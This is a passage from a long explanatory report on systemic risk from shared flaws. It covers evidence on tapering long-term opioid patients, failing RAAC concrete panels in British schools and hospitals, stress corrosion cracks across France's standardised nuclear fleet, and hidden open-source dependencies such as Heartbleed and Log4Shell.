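An odds ratio above 1 means that the outcome was more common among people who tapered. For overdose, the interval runs from a fall of a fifth to a rise of a half, so it is unclear whether tapering is linked to more or fewer overdoses. Dhillon and colleagues call the evidence low quality. Its main weakness, which a large number of patients does not fix, is that doctors often reduce the dose because they are already worried about a patient, for instance because of signs of misuse or depression. Such patients are more likely to come to harm whether or not the dose changes. According to The Hospitalist, one team that left out patients with evidence of misuse still found slightly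 more overdoses and suicidal events after tapering, which makes it less likely that this bias explains the whole effect.

Only randomised trials could remove the bias, and few exist. Ellerbroek and colleagues combined three small ones, with 160 patients in total, in which doctors moved patients to a longer-acting opioid, then either tapered the dose or kept it stable. In the tapering groups 91% dropped out, mostly because they could not manage on less, compared with 34% of those on a stable dose. Many of these patients were addicted, so others may do better. *Optimizing Opioid Use in Pain Management* describes a trial in which patients were taught to manage their pain while they reduced their opioids. After a year 29% had stopped completely, compared with 7% of those who had the usual care. That is a large improvement, though most patients were still taking opioids.

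Many people stop taking opioids without any support. Ellerbroek and colleagues cite studies in which a third to a half of attempts to stop were abrupt. The FDA first warned against stopping abruptly in 2019, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills, a consumer publication on drug safety. The agency repeated the warning on the 2025 labels, saying that sudden changes had led to serious withdrawal symptoms, uncontrolled pain and suicide.

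### Patients who lost a drug that helped them

Some patients and doctors argue that the campaign against overprescribing repeated the original mistake, because health authorities changed the treatment of millions of people before anyone had tested the change. The 2022 CDC guideline largely accepts this. Dowell and colleagues write that policymakers and doctors misapplied the CDC's 2016 advice by cutting doses quickly, enforcing fixed limits, dropping patients, and extending the rules to people with cancer. They say this contributed to untreated pain, withdrawal, overdose and suicidal behaviour. They also cite a study in which doctors who saw signs of misuse were more likely to stop opioids for Black patients than for white ones.

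The patients' strongest argument is that the evidence against starting opioids does not apply to stopping them. SPACE compared people at the beginning of treatment. A person who has taken opioids for ten years must choose between continuing and going through withdrawal, which may not make them feel better and which the observational studies suggest can be dangerous.

In the short trials, about one patient in seven got relief they would not have had otherwise, and some of them may keep benefiting for years even if the average patient does not. At least 96% of the patients in the FDA's overdose study had no recorded overdose in five years, although many patients were lost to follow-up, which makes the figure less reassuring. Cutting prescriptions did not stop Americans from dying of overdoses, since fentanyl killed far more people after 2012 than prescription opioids had before.

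A patient's own experience is hard to accept as proof that an opioid works. Someone who accurately reports feeling terrible after missing a dose would feel just as bad if the drug relieved only withdrawal. In the EPOCH survey of 9,253 veterans who had been on opioids for at least six months, 56% rated the effectiveness of their pain treatment as fair or poor. This does not show that they would have been better off without the drugs, because people with the worst pain are the most likely to be taking them. Other treatments were also often hard to get. Dowell and colleagues say opioids became the mainstay of treatment because of a shortage of pain specialists and gaps in insurance.

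The CDC now gives separate advice for patients who have not started opioids and for those who already take them. Evidence for the second group is still limited. The National Academies' *Veterans, Prescription Opioids and Benzodiazepines, and Mortality, 2007–2019* (2025) notes that reports of individual harm from tapering had emerged with little research behind them. *Protocol for research examination of individual suicides occurring in chronic pain* (November 2025) describes a plan to interview the families and friends of people who killed themselves after their opioids were reduced. No list of these families exists, so the researchers have to find them one by one.

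## Lightweight concrete in British public buildings

Reinforced autoclaved aerated concrete (RAAC) is a lightweight concrete full of gas bubbles. From the 1950s to the mid-1990s, British builders used planks of it for the flat roofs of schools, hospitals and other public buildings, and sometimes for walls. Engineers have estimated a plank's useful life at about 30 years, but many stayed in place for 50 or more. On 31 August 2023, days before the start of term, the Department for Education told schools in England to stop using any room with RAAC in it unless they had already made it safe.

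Latency in this case is the time a concrete plank takes to weaken. That time depends on how well the factory made the plank, how the builders fitted it and whether the roof leaks, so two planks of the same age can be in very different condition. As of March 2023, the Department for Education knew of no pupil or teacher hurt by a structural failure in a school.

### A quick way to roof a school

To make aerated concrete, a factory leaves out the gravel or crushed stone found in ordinary concrete and adds a chemical, usually aluminium powder, that releases gas into the wet mix. The mix rises like dough and then hardens in an autoclave, a sealed chamber of hot, pressurised steam. The finished concrete weighs about a quarter as much as ordinary concrete. To make a plank, the factory places a steel mesh in the mould and pours the mix around it. Water can get into the porous concrete, so the factory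 coats the steel with bitumen or cement latex to protect it from rust.

Planks of reinforced autoclaved aerated concrete (RAAC) were easy to lift and cut, and their low weight meant they needed less structure to hold them up. That suited councils that had to build schools fast as the population grew and children stayed in education for longer. The National Audit Office's *Condition of school buildings* (2023) reports that, between 1940 and 1980, many councils turned to quick factory-made building systems with an expected life of 30 to 40 years. Hundreds of thousands of RAAC panels went into British buildings, according to Loughborough University's *Professor Chris Goodier gives oral evidence to Education Select Committee*. Blocks of the same concrete without steel are still common in walls, and *Reinforced autoclaved aerated concrete (RAAC)*, a guide from the surveyors' professional body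 RICS, says they are safe when builders use them correctly.

### How a panel fails

A roof plank lies across two supports like a shelf. Its own weight and anything on top bend it downwards, which stretches the underside. Concrete cracks easily when stretched, so steel bars run along the bottom of the plank to take the pull. If the plank has span L and carries a load w on each metre, then

bending moment at the middle = wL²/8

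shear force at each end = wL/2

The bending moment measures the folding effect of the load, which is greatest in the middle. The shear force measures its slicing effect, which is greatest beside the supports.

Steel bars can carry tension only if they do not slide through the concrete. Ordinary concrete grips the bars along their whole length, but aerated concrete is too weak to grip them well, so manufacturers welded short bars across the long ones to anchor them. *Failure of Reinforced Autoclaved Aerated Concrete (RAAC) Planks* (2019), by the Standing Committee on Structural Safety (SCOSS), lists too few crossbars among the main defects of roofs that failed in the 1980s. Some planks in those roofs were also too thin for their span or had steel at the wrong depth.

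A plank that is too weak in the middle usually fails slowly, sagging as cracks form across its underside. In some roofs, planks had sunk by about a hundredth of their span, which is 5 cm for a 5-metre plank. Rain filling a hollow that deep adds about 33 kg per square metre, more than a third of the weight of a typical plank 15 cm thick. The extra load deepens the hollow, and the strain can split the waterproof covering. Once water reaches the steel, it forms rust, which takes up more room than the metal it replaces and breaks the concrete away. SCOSS reports rust in exposed wall panels even where the bitumen coating looked intact, and severe rust in panels beside showers and toilets.

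A plank that is weak at its ends may collapse with almost no warning. Shear opens a diagonal crack near the support. If the long bars cross the crack and a crossbar anchors them above the support, the steel can still hold the plank up. If the bars stop short, only the weak concrete resists the shear, and the plank can fall suddenly.

Builders could unknowingly create this weakness by cutting a plank to length on site. Factories normally set the crossbars closer together near the ends, so cutting removed the best-anchored part. Too narrow a ledge was also dangerous, because the last crossbar could end up over the room instead of the support. SCOSS treats a ledge of less than 40 mm as a warning sign. It also asks owners whether anyone has resurfaced the roof, since new layers add weight and a black finish absorbs more heat, which makes the planks move.

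### Warnings from the 1990s to 2022

Many roofs built in the mid-1960s failed in the 1980s, and owners demolished a large proportion of them. In 1996 the Building Research Establishment (BRE), Britain's main construction laboratory, reported sagging, cracking and early rust in roof planks designed before 1980. It advised owners to look for sagging planks and standing water on the roof. In February 1999 the Standing Committee on Structural Safety recommended inspecting all such roofs, including those of schools, and in 2002 BRE published test results and more advice on inspection.

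Inspectors who followed this advice were looking mainly for failure in bending. Rushton (2019) told surveyors in *Identifying problematic RAAC planks* that sagging and cracks across the plank had been thought a key warning sign, but that sudden failure was a much more serious risk. The evidence came from Singlewell Primary School in Kent, where part of the roof collapsed on a weekend in July 2018 while the building was empty. Investigators found shear cracks beside a support and possible signs that the reinforcing steel had stopped short of it. The roof had a new surface, and the weather was hot.

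The same lesson could have been learned from an earlier collapse in 2017, when a school roof fell into an empty classroom. CROSS, a scheme that lets engineers report dangers in confidence, describes the collapse in its *Confidential Reporting on Structural Safety newsletter 58*. The school had altered the structure and left the planks with too little support at their ends. The engineer who investigated the collapse contacted CROSS only after reading the SCOSS alert of May 2019.

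Warnings became more frequent after the Kent collapse. Most of the dates below are from the National Audit Office, and the last is from Construction Management's *Reinforced autoclaved aerated concrete (RAAC)*.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2018 | The DfE learns of the Kent collapse, three months after it happened |
| December 2018 | The DfE and the Local Government Association warn school owners |
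| May 2019 | SCOSS warns that planks from before 1980 are past their expected life and asks owners to find and assess them |
| November 2019 | The Office of Government Property passes on advice to replace all planks installed before 1980 |
| February 2020 | The DfE adds RAAC to a survey of school buildings due to run from 2021 to 2026 |
| February 2021 | The DfE publishes a guide to identifying RAAC |
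| July 2021 | The DfE concludes that it has too little data to know how much RAAC schools contain |
| March 2022 | The DfE sends school owners a questionnaire |
| September 2022 | The Office of Government Property tells property managers that RAAC is "life-expired and liable to collapse" |

More than three years passed between the first warning to school owners and the questionnaire. In 2019 the Department for Education completed a £38 million survey covering 99.8% of schools, but its surveyors recorded only what they could see and did not collect data on reinforced autoclaved aerated concrete (RAAC).

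### Owners who did not know what they had

The DfE had to ask owners because Britain had no central register of RAAC buildings. Old construction records might not mention the material, and SCOSS warned that a gap in the records did not prove a roof was free of it. About 3,000 councils, academy trusts and other bodies are responsible for England's schools, and some are too small to employ a buildings expert. The DfE's biggest concern was that some of these bodies did not know they had a problem.

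The Department for Education (DfE) concentrated on 14,900 schools with buildings from between 1930 and 1990. It chose 1930, two decades before builders used RAAC in schools, because people often misjudge a building's age. By May 2023, 6,300 of these schools said they had finished checking for RAAC. The other 8,600 had not replied, had not finished or were unaware of the risk. The DfE had a list of 572 schools that might contain RAAC, and specialists had visited 196 of them. They confirmed it in 65 schools, 24 of which needed immediate action.

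Inspecting schools for RAAC was fairly cheap. The DfE set aside £6 million for 600 specialist visits, or £10,000 each. At that price, visits to all 14,900 schools would have cost about £150 million. By October 2025 the department had spent £211 million on making RAAC safe or removing it, and most of the rebuilding was still to come. An earlier search would have let schools plan the work instead of losing rooms at a few days' notice, though it would not have avoided the cost of dealing with the panels. A shortage of qualified engineers might have slowed the search.

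### The order of August 2023

Until the summer of 2023, the Department for Education told schools to empty rooms only where an engineer had graded the concrete panels as critical. The House of Commons Education Committee's *Foundations of Learning* (2026) describes how three failures ended that policy. In late July, a panel in a British school outside England gave way but jammed in place, so the department's experts could spend two days examining it. They concluded that they would not have graded it critical before it failed. In August, panels that would also have passed a visual inspection failed in a commercial building and in an English school.

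Officials advised junior ministers on 21 August to close the affected areas, and the Department for Education issued the order ten days later. Nineteen schools delayed the start of term and four taught entirely online. Andy Walls of the head teachers' union NAHT told the committee that the process was chaotic and that surveyors were still on their way to some schools while others were sending pupils home.

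The decision was reasonable despite its bad timing. Grading relied largely on visible damage, but the failures showed that this did not distinguish dangerous panels from safe ones. Engineers could not check the steel at the ends of every panel before term, so the alternative was to seat children under roofs whose grades the department no longer trusted.

### Replacing the schools

The DfE eventually confirmed RAAC in 237 schools and colleges, about 1% of those in England. According to a UK government press release from autumn 2025, 123 of them will be rebuilt or refurbished under a national rebuilding programme, 108 are receiving grants to remove the panels, and six have other arrangements. By February 2026, 71 schools and colleges were free of RAAC. In its reply to the House of Commons Education Committee, published that April, the government promised that by 2029 every remaining school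 will either be free of it or have a rebuilding project "in delivery".

A school rebuilding project can count as "in delivery" before construction starts. In September 2025 the Department for Education counted 71 RAAC schools as in the process of being rebuilt, but *In delivery?* (Dyson, 2026) reported in October 2026 that work had yet to begin at 100 of the schools promised a rebuild. If the total number promised a rebuild is still 123, work had started at no more than 23, so at least 48 of the 71 schools were still waiting for construction a year later.

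The whole programme will cost almost £20 billion for just over 750 schools, or about £26 million each. At that average, the 123 RAAC schools would cost about £3 billion, though some need only one block replaced. Witnesses told the committee that the programme did not expand when the RAAC schools joined it, so other schools in poor condition had to wait longer. Removing the panels can also disturb asbestos, which forces a school to close until specialists deal with it.

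Some pupils have had lessons in temporary classrooms and marquees. A child who started secondary school in September 2023 will sit GCSEs in 2028, a year before the government's deadline.

These delays follow years of spending below what the department thought necessary. In 2020 it recommended spending £5.3 billion a year on school buildings once its rebuilding programme had expanded. It asked for an average of £4 billion a year until then, and the Treasury allocated £3.1 billion.

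### Hospitals that could not close

Hospitals found it harder to stop using RAAC. In July 2023 the National Audit Office's *Progress with the New Hospital Programme* reported 41 buildings containing RAAC at 23 hospital trusts and described seven entire hospitals as structurally unsound. According to Mott MacDonald's *RAAC strategic planning* (2025), an engineering report for the health department, the seven were built between 1970 and 1983 and consist almost entirely of RAAC panels and planks. By the 30-year estimate, their useful lives ended between 2000 and 2013.

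A school can put a class in a temporary building, but a hospital needs its emergency department, operating theatres and intensive care unit close together. Mott MacDonald found that this makes hospitals difficult to replace one part at a time. A hospital's layout therefore meets the economists' condition for lock-in, that the parts of a system must fit each other.

An independent report in 2022 recommended replacing the seven hospitals by 2030 at the latest. In *New Hospital Programme on firmer footing* (2026), the National Audit Office expects the replacements to open in 2032–33, when the oldest of the seven will be more than 60 years old. By 2025 the existing hospitals had needed over £500 million of work to prevent structural failure, or more than £6,000 for each of their roughly 80,000 roof planks. Temporary safety measures at West Suffolk Hospital alone will cost £65 million, according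 to Construction Briefing's *Crumbling UK hospitals highlight problems with reinforced autoclaved aerated concrete*.

The work is mostly adding supports under the full length of a plank or under its ends. An end support widens the ledge, so a plank that cracks near the wall still has something beneath it. But builders cannot reach every plank in a working hospital. Typically about 1% are inaccessible, and 6% at one site, which leaves at least 800 planks without this protection.

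RAAC has been easier to remove from hospitals that contain less of it. Seven of these hospitals were free of it by September 2025, and the government expected another 12 to follow by March 2026. The health department has committed to removing RAAC from all health service buildings by 2035.

### Whether sound panels can stay in service

Most RAAC panels have never failed, and some engineers think the public alarm went too far. Around 2021, Loughborough University began testing panels for the health service, the first such work since BRE's. Chris Gorse, one of the researchers, told Building Design that some cracked panels, 40 to 50 years old and with rusted steel, could still carry a load. His colleague Chris Goodier said in BBC News' *Experts warn RAAC concrete affects thousands of UK buildings* that most affected buildings were probably not dangerous but should be inspected.

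Manufacturers elsewhere still make RAAC, and Loughborough University considers it suitable if properly designed, made, installed and maintained. Its researchers found that panels from the 1950s, 1960s and 1970s often did not meet those conditions. Building's *Problems centre on reinforcement positioning at the ends of RAAC planks* reports these findings and the opposing view that the material is inherently risky and that manufacturers mis-sold it. SCOSS accepts regular inspection for some roofs but recommends that owners consider replacement where a roof's strength is in doubt or there is evidence of leaks.

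Loughborough's findings are good evidence for keeping a dry panel whose ends an engineer has checked or supported, but much weaker evidence about panels that nobody has examined closely. Gorse's team found panels in terrible condition that held, while the panels that failed in 2023 would have passed a visual inspection, so an owner cannot tell much from looking at the ceiling.

The lack of known injuries is also weak evidence that the panels were safe. Panels failed in at least four schools between 2017 and 2023. English schools teach for about six and a half hours a day on 190 days a year, or 14% of the year. If failures happen at random times, the chance that all four would fall outside lessons is more than half. At the same rate, a panel would fail during lessons about once every 12 years. With only four cases, the true interval could be anywhere from 5 to 45 years, and the count excludes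 any unreported failures. The risk to a particular child was small, but the panels were getting older and owners could not tell which ones were weak.

Mott MacDonald, which makes the most careful case for keeping panels in service, concludes that the seven hospitals can stay open after 2030 and that their panels may remain serviceable until 2040, although costs and risks will rise and replacement remains urgent. Staff would have to keep the panels dry by repairing roofs and the ageing water pipes above the panels. The estimate also depends on engineers' understanding of RAAC not changing again, as it did after the Kent collapse in 2018 and in the summer of 2023.

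## Cracked pipes in France's standardised nuclear reactors

France gets most of its electricity from 57 nuclear reactors, nearly all of them copies of a few designs. In October 2021 a routine inspection of one reactor, Civaux 1 in western France, found signs of cracks in pipes that connect to its cooling circuit. The cause was a form of corrosion that engineers had not expected there, and any of the other reactors might have had it too. Électricité de France (EDF), the state-owned company that runs them all, shut twelve reactors for checks, and France's nuclear output in 2022 was the lowest since 1988. No pipe broke, and there was no accident.

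EDF had built many of its pipes to the same design. It knew where all its pipes were, whereas British officials spent years trying to find out which schools contained RAAC.

### A fleet built in series

France had little oil or gas of its own. In 1974, months after oil prices soared, the government chose nuclear power as the country's main source of electricity, and EDF began ordering reactors in batches. All of them were pressurised-water reactors, in which water under high pressure carries heat away from the core. The first French reactor of the new 900-megawatt (MW) size did not produce power until 1977, so EDF was ordering more of them before it had operated one.

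France followed its 900 MW reactors with 20 of 1,300 MW, first the P4 version and then the P'4, and later with four of 1,450 MW, called N4. According to IRSN (2013), the public institute that gave the nuclear regulator technical advice, 30 of the 58 reactors running in 2013 had started up within six years of each other. Nuclear power supplied about three-quarters of French electricity from the 1990s. In 2018 the share was still 72%, the highest in the world.

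Building the same plant many times spreads the design cost over all the copies, and crews learn from one site to the next. It also helps once the reactors are running. Bernard Doroszczuk, then president of the nuclear safety authority (ASN), told a parliamentary inquiry that a single operator with 56 reactors gathers experience faster (Assemblée nationale, *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de MM. Bernard Doroszczuk*, 2023). In the same hearing, he blamed the long delays to the newer reactor at Flamanville mainly on a loss of industrial skills, but added that its builders were working on a new design without the experience that a series brings.

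A standardised fleet is vulnerable to defects that its reactors share. Suppose each of 56 reactors has a 1% chance in a given year of developing a fault that forces it to shut. On average 0.56 reactors will shut each year, whether the faults are independent or shared. If the faults are independent, the chance that twelve or more reactors shut in the same year is less than one in a trillion. If all the reactors share the same fault, the chance is one in a hundred, and all 56 shut together. France's fleet lies between these extremes because its reactors belong to several series that differ in detail.

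### Why engineers trusted the pipes

Stress corrosion cracking happens when a metal prone to it is under tension and in contact with a fluid that attacks it. The tension can come from the plant's operation or from welding, since molten metal shrinks as it cools and pulls on the steel beside it. According to IRSN's *Endommagement par corrosion sous contrainte de tuyauteries connectées au circuit primaire principal* (2022), cracks may take several decades to start, and until then inspectors have nothing to find. Once a crack exists, it can grow by about a millimetre a year.

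EDF made the pipes from low-carbon stainless steels, which resist this kind of cracking in reactor water, and its chemists monitored the water closely. IRSN knew of only about 150 cases in comparable pipework worldwide over 30 years. EDF had found some cracked stainless steel in its plants in the late 1990s, but traced the cracks to contaminated water. It then reviewed its reactors zone by zone and concluded that the pipes that later cracked were not at risk.

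There was some evidence against the engineers' view. Boiling-water reactors, which use similar steels in different water, had suffered widespread cracking, and in 2020 inspectors found a similar crack in a pressurised-water reactor at Ohi in Japan. The engineers' confidence was still reasonable, given how few cases they had seen. However, EDF inspected these pipes for thermal fatigue, the damage that repeated heating and cooling does to metal, and its equipment was poorly suited to finding anything else, so the lack of known cases in these pipes was weaker evidence than it seemed.

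### The find at Civaux

The cracked pipes belong to the safety injection system. If the main cooling circuit leaks, this system pumps in water containing boron to stop the nuclear reaction and cool the core. It is idle during normal operation. The cracks were between the main circuit and the first valve, where operators cannot isolate a leak.

EDF inspects each reactor thoroughly every ten years. At Civaux 1, ultrasound tests of the pipes produced unexpected echoes beside two welds on each of the four injection lines. An inspection in 2011 had found nothing. According to ASN's *Stress corrosion phenomenon detected on the safety injection system of Civaux NPP* (2021), EDF reported the echoes on 21 October and confirmed stress corrosion on 15 December, after cutting out the pipes for laboratory tests. Cédric Lewandowski, the EDF director in charge of the reactors, later told parliament that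 the cracks were 5 to 6 mm deep, in a wall 3 cm thick, and ran all the way round the pipe.

A crack can be dangerous before it goes through the pipe wall. In *Stress Corrosion Cracking in French Reactors*, a presentation by an ASN official, Simon (2024) puts the critical depth at about 5 to 7 mm on cautious assumptions. If the 2011 inspection at Civaux was right to find no cracks, they grew by at least half a millimetre a year and reached that range before the next inspection, so a ten-year interval was barely short enough. If the inspection missed them, they were older and had grown more slowly. Ultrasound can miss a crack in stainless steel because the metal's grain also reflects sound, which can hide the crack's echo.

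EDF had already shut Civaux 2 in November and found the same echoes there. In December it decided to shut the two reactors at Chooz in north-eastern France, the only others of the N4 design, although both had been through ten-yearly inspections in 2019 and 2020. At least one of them also had cracked pipes. Inspectors then found a crack at Penly 1, which is of a different design, the P'4, and EDF realised that the flaw might affect its whole fleet.

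EDF picked reference reactors from each series and re-read ten years of inspection records. That added seven reactors to the list, bringing the total to twelve. Lewandowski testified in the Assemblée nationale's *Audition publique sur les problèmes de corrosion sous contrainte* (2022) that the checks took so long because the ultrasound of the time could not measure the depth of a crack, and EDF therefore had to cut the pipes out. In the first half of 2022, its laboratories examined 115 welds.

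The newest reactors were the worst affected. EDF rated the 32 reactors of 900 MW and the eight P4s as barely sensitive to cracking, and the twelve P'4s and four N4s as sensitive or highly sensitive. The main difference was the layout of the pipes. Each injection line holds still water between the main circuit and a closed valve, and hot water swirls in from the main circuit. A short line stays evenly hot, but in a long line the hot water settles on top of the cooler water beyond, so the top of the pipe expands more than the bottom and puts stress on the welds. ASN's expert group noted that designers had moved the first valve further from the main circuit from one series to the next (ASN, 2022).

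A change between versions of a standard design, which seemed harmless given what was known at the time, created the flaw, and copying the design spread it to 16 reactors. In 2013 IRSN had warned that the oldest reactors would not necessarily be the first to have problems.

EDF's inspectors found the cracks before any pipe leaked. They were looking for something else, and Doroszczuk called the discovery fortuitous. He also cited it in defence of the ten-yearly inspections, without which the cracks would have gone on growing.

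### What a break would have done

Doroszczuk told the hearing that a break in one of these pipes would have been an accident, with damage to the plant, possibly the permanent loss of the reactor and moderate releases of radioactivity outside. Some cracks were close to the size at which the pipe might break if the injection system started up. A sound reactor should cope with one broken line. IRSN's *Corrosion sous contrainte affectant les réacteurs EDF* (2022), a set of slides for a public meeting, states that the safety case covers such a break and that even two simultaneous breaks would not melt the core of a 1,300 MW reactor.

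EDF kept some reactors running even though their pipes might have cracks. From April 2022 it monitored these reactors more closely for leaks and tried to avoid sudden temperature changes in the pipes. EDF (2022) calculated that a crack right through the wall of one type of injection line would be stable if it extended 45 degrees, or an eighth of the way, round the pipe. Such a pipe should leak before it breaks, giving operators time to shut down the reactor. The calculation is reassuring only for cracks that short, and the cracks at Civaux, though shallow, went all the way round.

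### The output lost in 2022

The grid operator, RTE (2023), reported that French reactors were available for only 54% of 2022. EDF's *2022 Annual Results* (2023) show how this affected the company, and Zawya's *France's 2022 electricity production falls to 30-year low* (2023) covers the electricity trade.

| | 2022 | Before |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear output | 279 TWh | 361 TWh (2021) |
| Availability of reactors | 54% | 73% (average, 2015–2019) |
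| Nuclear share of French electricity | 63% | 69% (2021) |
| Electricity trade | net imports of 16.5 TWh | last a net importer in 1980 |
| EDF's core earnings | −€5 billion | +€18 billion (2021) |

In August 2022 reactor availability fell below 35%, according to Enerdata's *EDF's power generation in France reached a record low in 2022*. On 1 November, 30 of the 56 reactors then in service were running.

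The cracks explain much but not all of the fall in output. The twelve reactors had about 14.6 gigawatts (GW) of capacity, 24% of the fleet's total. At normal availability they would have produced about 93 TWh in a year, more than the 82 TWh drop. But some were due for long maintenance anyway, and six were repaired by late October. The pandemic had also delayed work at other plants.

Enerdata points out that EDF's net loss of €17.9 billion also reflects government limits on the prices it could charge and a drought that cut hydroelectric output. EDF had to buy replacement power just as Russia's war in Ukraine was pushing prices to records, so the cracks cost far more than they would have in a year of cheap gas. Banque de France's *Solde énergétique en 2022* (2023) estimates that France's electricity trade balance worsened by more than €10 billion, or 0.4% of GDP, mainly because of the lost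 nuclear output.

### Repairs and later cracks

EDF could have asked to keep running cracked reactors, but French rules require a long technical review first, and it judged that replacing the pipes would be faster. Welders replaced the affected sections with new ones of the same design, using methods close to the original ones because there was no time to get others approved. Few people had the skills, so EDF's contractors brought in welders from North America. The welders worked near the main cooling circuit, where radiation restricts how long anyone can stay.

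Standardisation then helped EDF deal with the problem. It ordered the parts in bulk from Italian forges and had them within six months. In under a year it developed an ultrasound technique that could measure the depth of cracks, and used it across the fleet. It also decided to replace the suspect pipes at all the P'4 reactors without waiting to find cracks in each. Output rose by 41.4 TWh in 2023, according to EDF's *2023 Annual Results* (2024), recovering about half of the previous year's fall.

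In early 2023 inspectors found a much deeper crack at Penly 1. According to ASN's *Stress corrosion* (2023), it was 23 mm deep in a wall 27 mm thick and extended a quarter of the way round the pipe. EDF had thought that line was not susceptible to stress corrosion. During construction, workers had ground out a flaw in the weld and welded it again. Normally the steel deeper in the wall is under compression, which slows a crack once it is about a quarter of the way through. Simon reports that some repairs remove this protection, and that every crack at least 6 mm deep was in a repaired weld. Many other repaired welds had no cracks.

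The shared pipe layout made 16 reactors vulnerable, but the deepest crack, at Penly, came from what one crew had done to one weld decades earlier. An inspection plan based only on the design would have missed it, so EDF agreed to check every weld in these systems that builders had repaired, along with samples of the rest.

By February 2024 inspectors had made 972 weld inspections and found 54 cracks more than 2 mm deep. By the end of 2025 the number of significant cracks had passed 80, according to ASNR, the authority formed that year by merging ASN and IRSN. Some were serious enough to cast doubt on the strength of the pipe. ASNR considers the situation under control because EDF knows which pipes are prone to cracking and can inspect and replace them, but it wants EDF to understand better why the cracks form. The roles of temperature and of oxygen in the still water remain uncertain.

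Replacing a cracked pipe with an identical one leaves the layout that encouraged the crack, so the new pipe can crack too. In June 2025 inspectors found signs of stress corrosion at Civaux 2 on pipes that EDF had already repaired, Nuclear Engineering International reported. Before anyone had confirmed the finding, the price of electricity for delivery the following year rose from €62 to over €68 per megawatt-hour in one morning (Energy Market Price, 2025).

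In September 2026 EDF extended an outage at Gravelines 5, a 900 MW reactor, by seven weeks to 25 January 2027 after finding signs of corrosion (nuclear-news, *EDF Extends Reactor Outage Until January After Corrosion Signs*, 2026). EDF will have to reconsider how safe its older designs are if the cause proves to be stress corrosion in the injection lines, but not if it is another kind of corrosion.

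### Safety and supply

The regulator, ASN, had argued informally since the mid-2000s that France needed spare generating capacity in case a shared flaw forced it to stop several reactors at once. In April 2013 its president, Pierre-Franck Chevet, told parliament that such a situation was plausible. ASN made the point in a formal opinion in May, which *La lettre de l'Autorité de sûreté nucléaire* (2013) summarises, and IRSN asked for large margins a month later. Doroszczuk said in 2023 that nobody had listened.

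France had a smaller warning in the winter of 2016–17, when ASN told EDF to check twelve reactors within three months because some steam generators contained steel with too much carbon, which can make it brittle.

Antoine Armand, the deputy who was writing the inquiry's report, asked Doroszczuk whether calls for spare capacity amounted to advice on energy policy, which is outside the regulator's remit. Doroszczuk answered that they were about safety, because without spare capacity, a decision to shut a dangerous reactor conflicts with the public's need for electricity. He preferred to avoid that conflict, since ASN must by law consider only safety.

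Spare capacity is expensive, and in most years it isn't needed. If keeping a power station on standby costs €60 per kilowatt a year, enough stations to replace the twelve reactors would have cost about €0.9 billion a year, or €7 billion from the 2013 warning to the discovery at Civaux. That is less than the €10 billion by which the electricity trade balance worsened in 2022. But if the standby stations burned gas, they would have had to buy it at that year's extreme prices, so they would have saved only part of the €10 billion. The financial case for them is therefore doubtful, and their main benefit would have been to let France shut reactors without fear of blackouts.

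RTE reports no interruption of supply in France during the winter of 2022–2023. Demand had fallen, neighbouring countries sold France power, and the authorities asked households and firms to use less. *Bilan de l'hiver 2022-2023*, RTE's review of the winter, records only one marked cold spell, in early December (Piechaczyk, Roubin and Veyrenc, 2023).

If the winter had been colder, or neighbouring countries had had no electricity to sell, France would have had two choices. The government could have ordered power cuts, which endanger people who depend on electricity for heating or medical equipment. Or EDF could have kept running reactors with cracks like those at Civaux, relying on the same leak monitoring and calculations as for the rest of the fleet. Probably no pipe would have broken that winter, since the cracks had been there for some time. But EDF did not yet know how deep they were,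 and the crack at Penly 1 later proved far deeper than EDF had expected from its analysis. A broken pipe would also have made it very hard to justify running the other reactors, so France might have had to shut many more than twelve while already short of power.

ASNR repeated the call for margins in its report on 2025. Doroszczuk told the Assemblée nationale that no new reactors would be ready for 10 to 15 years, so the extra capacity would have to come from elsewhere. The existing reactors will also age together, and he expects about 63 GW to close over a short period, probably after 2050. ASNR has asked EDF to study whether its reactors can run for 60 years and beyond, and is due to give its opinion at the end of 2026.

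EDF plans to replace part of the fleet with another series of six, and possibly fourteen, EPR2 reactors. In response to the French cracks, European regulators have recommended shorter pipes before the first valve, fewer welds and less temperature variation. They also recommend that the operator keep a record of every weld repair for the life of the plant. In February 2024 EDF had not yet signed the contracts for the pipes, so it could still make most of these changes in the design.

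## Open-source code on which the internet relies

Programmers publish open-source code for anyone to read, use and change, usually free of charge. Volunteers write much of this code, and companies build it into websites, bank systems, phones and factory equipment. Heartbleed, a flaw that researchers disclosed in April 2014, had been in a popular encryption library for more than two years. Log4Shell, disclosed in December 2021, had been in a logging library for more than eight years. Both times, companies and governments had to repair a large number of systems across the internet quickly.

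Each of these flaws was in every copy of the software, like the pipe layout that EDF repeated in 16 reactors. Updating one copy is far easier than replacing a pipe, but the repairs still took a long time. This was partly because many owners did not know they had the faulty code, just as many British schools did not know what was in their roofs.

### Code that nobody chose

A *library* is ready-made code for a common job, such as encrypting a message or sorting a list. Libraries use other libraries. Suppose a developer picks 10 for a program, each of those uses 5 more, and each of these uses 3. The program then contains 10 + 50 + 150 = 210 libraries, or fewer if some overlap. A company that buys the finished program often has no list of the libraries in it.

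This is *hidden dependence*, reliance on a component that the owner of a system does not know is there. Google (2021) found that more than 17,000 packages, about 4% of the main public store for the Java programming language, depended on the faulty component of Log4j, the library with the Log4Shell flaw. An earlier count, which included a related component that turned out to be unaffected, found 35,863 packages that depended on the library, only about 7,000 of them directly. In most of the packages it was five levels down, and in some it was nine.

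### Heartbleed

The OpenSSL library encrypts the traffic between a website and its visitors. Its heartbeat feature lets one computer check that another is still connected by sending a short message, which the other sends back. OpenSSL did not check that the message was as long as its sender stated, so a server could reply with up to 64 kilobytes of other data from its memory, including passwords and the secret keys that prove a website's identity.

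A co-author of the heartbeat specification wrote OpenSSL's code for it, and the OpenSSL team reviewed the code before releasing it in March 2012. Neel Mehta, a security engineer at Google, found the Heartbleed flaw in that code on 21 March 2014. The security firm Codenomicon found it independently 12 days later, and OpenSSL published a fix on 7 April.

*The Matter of Heartbleed* estimates that 24 to 55% of the encrypted websites among the million most popular had the flaw. The range is wide because many owners had fixed their sites before anyone could scan them. Netcraft's *Half a million widely trusted websites vulnerable to Heartbleed bug* gives about 17%, but for all web servers with certificates from trusted authorities.

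Within a day, all but five of the top 100 sites were safe. Patching stalled after about two weeks, and 3% of the encrypted sites in the top million still had the flaw almost two months later. Besides updating OpenSSL, a site needed a new key, because someone might already have stolen the old one, and a new certificate, which confirms that the key belongs to the site. Of the sites still vulnerable after two days, only 10% replaced their certificates within a month, and 14% of those kept the old key, which made the replacement useless. When Durumeric and colleagues wrote to the operators of servers that were still vulnerable, patching rose by 47%, so many of these operators had probably been unaware of the problem.

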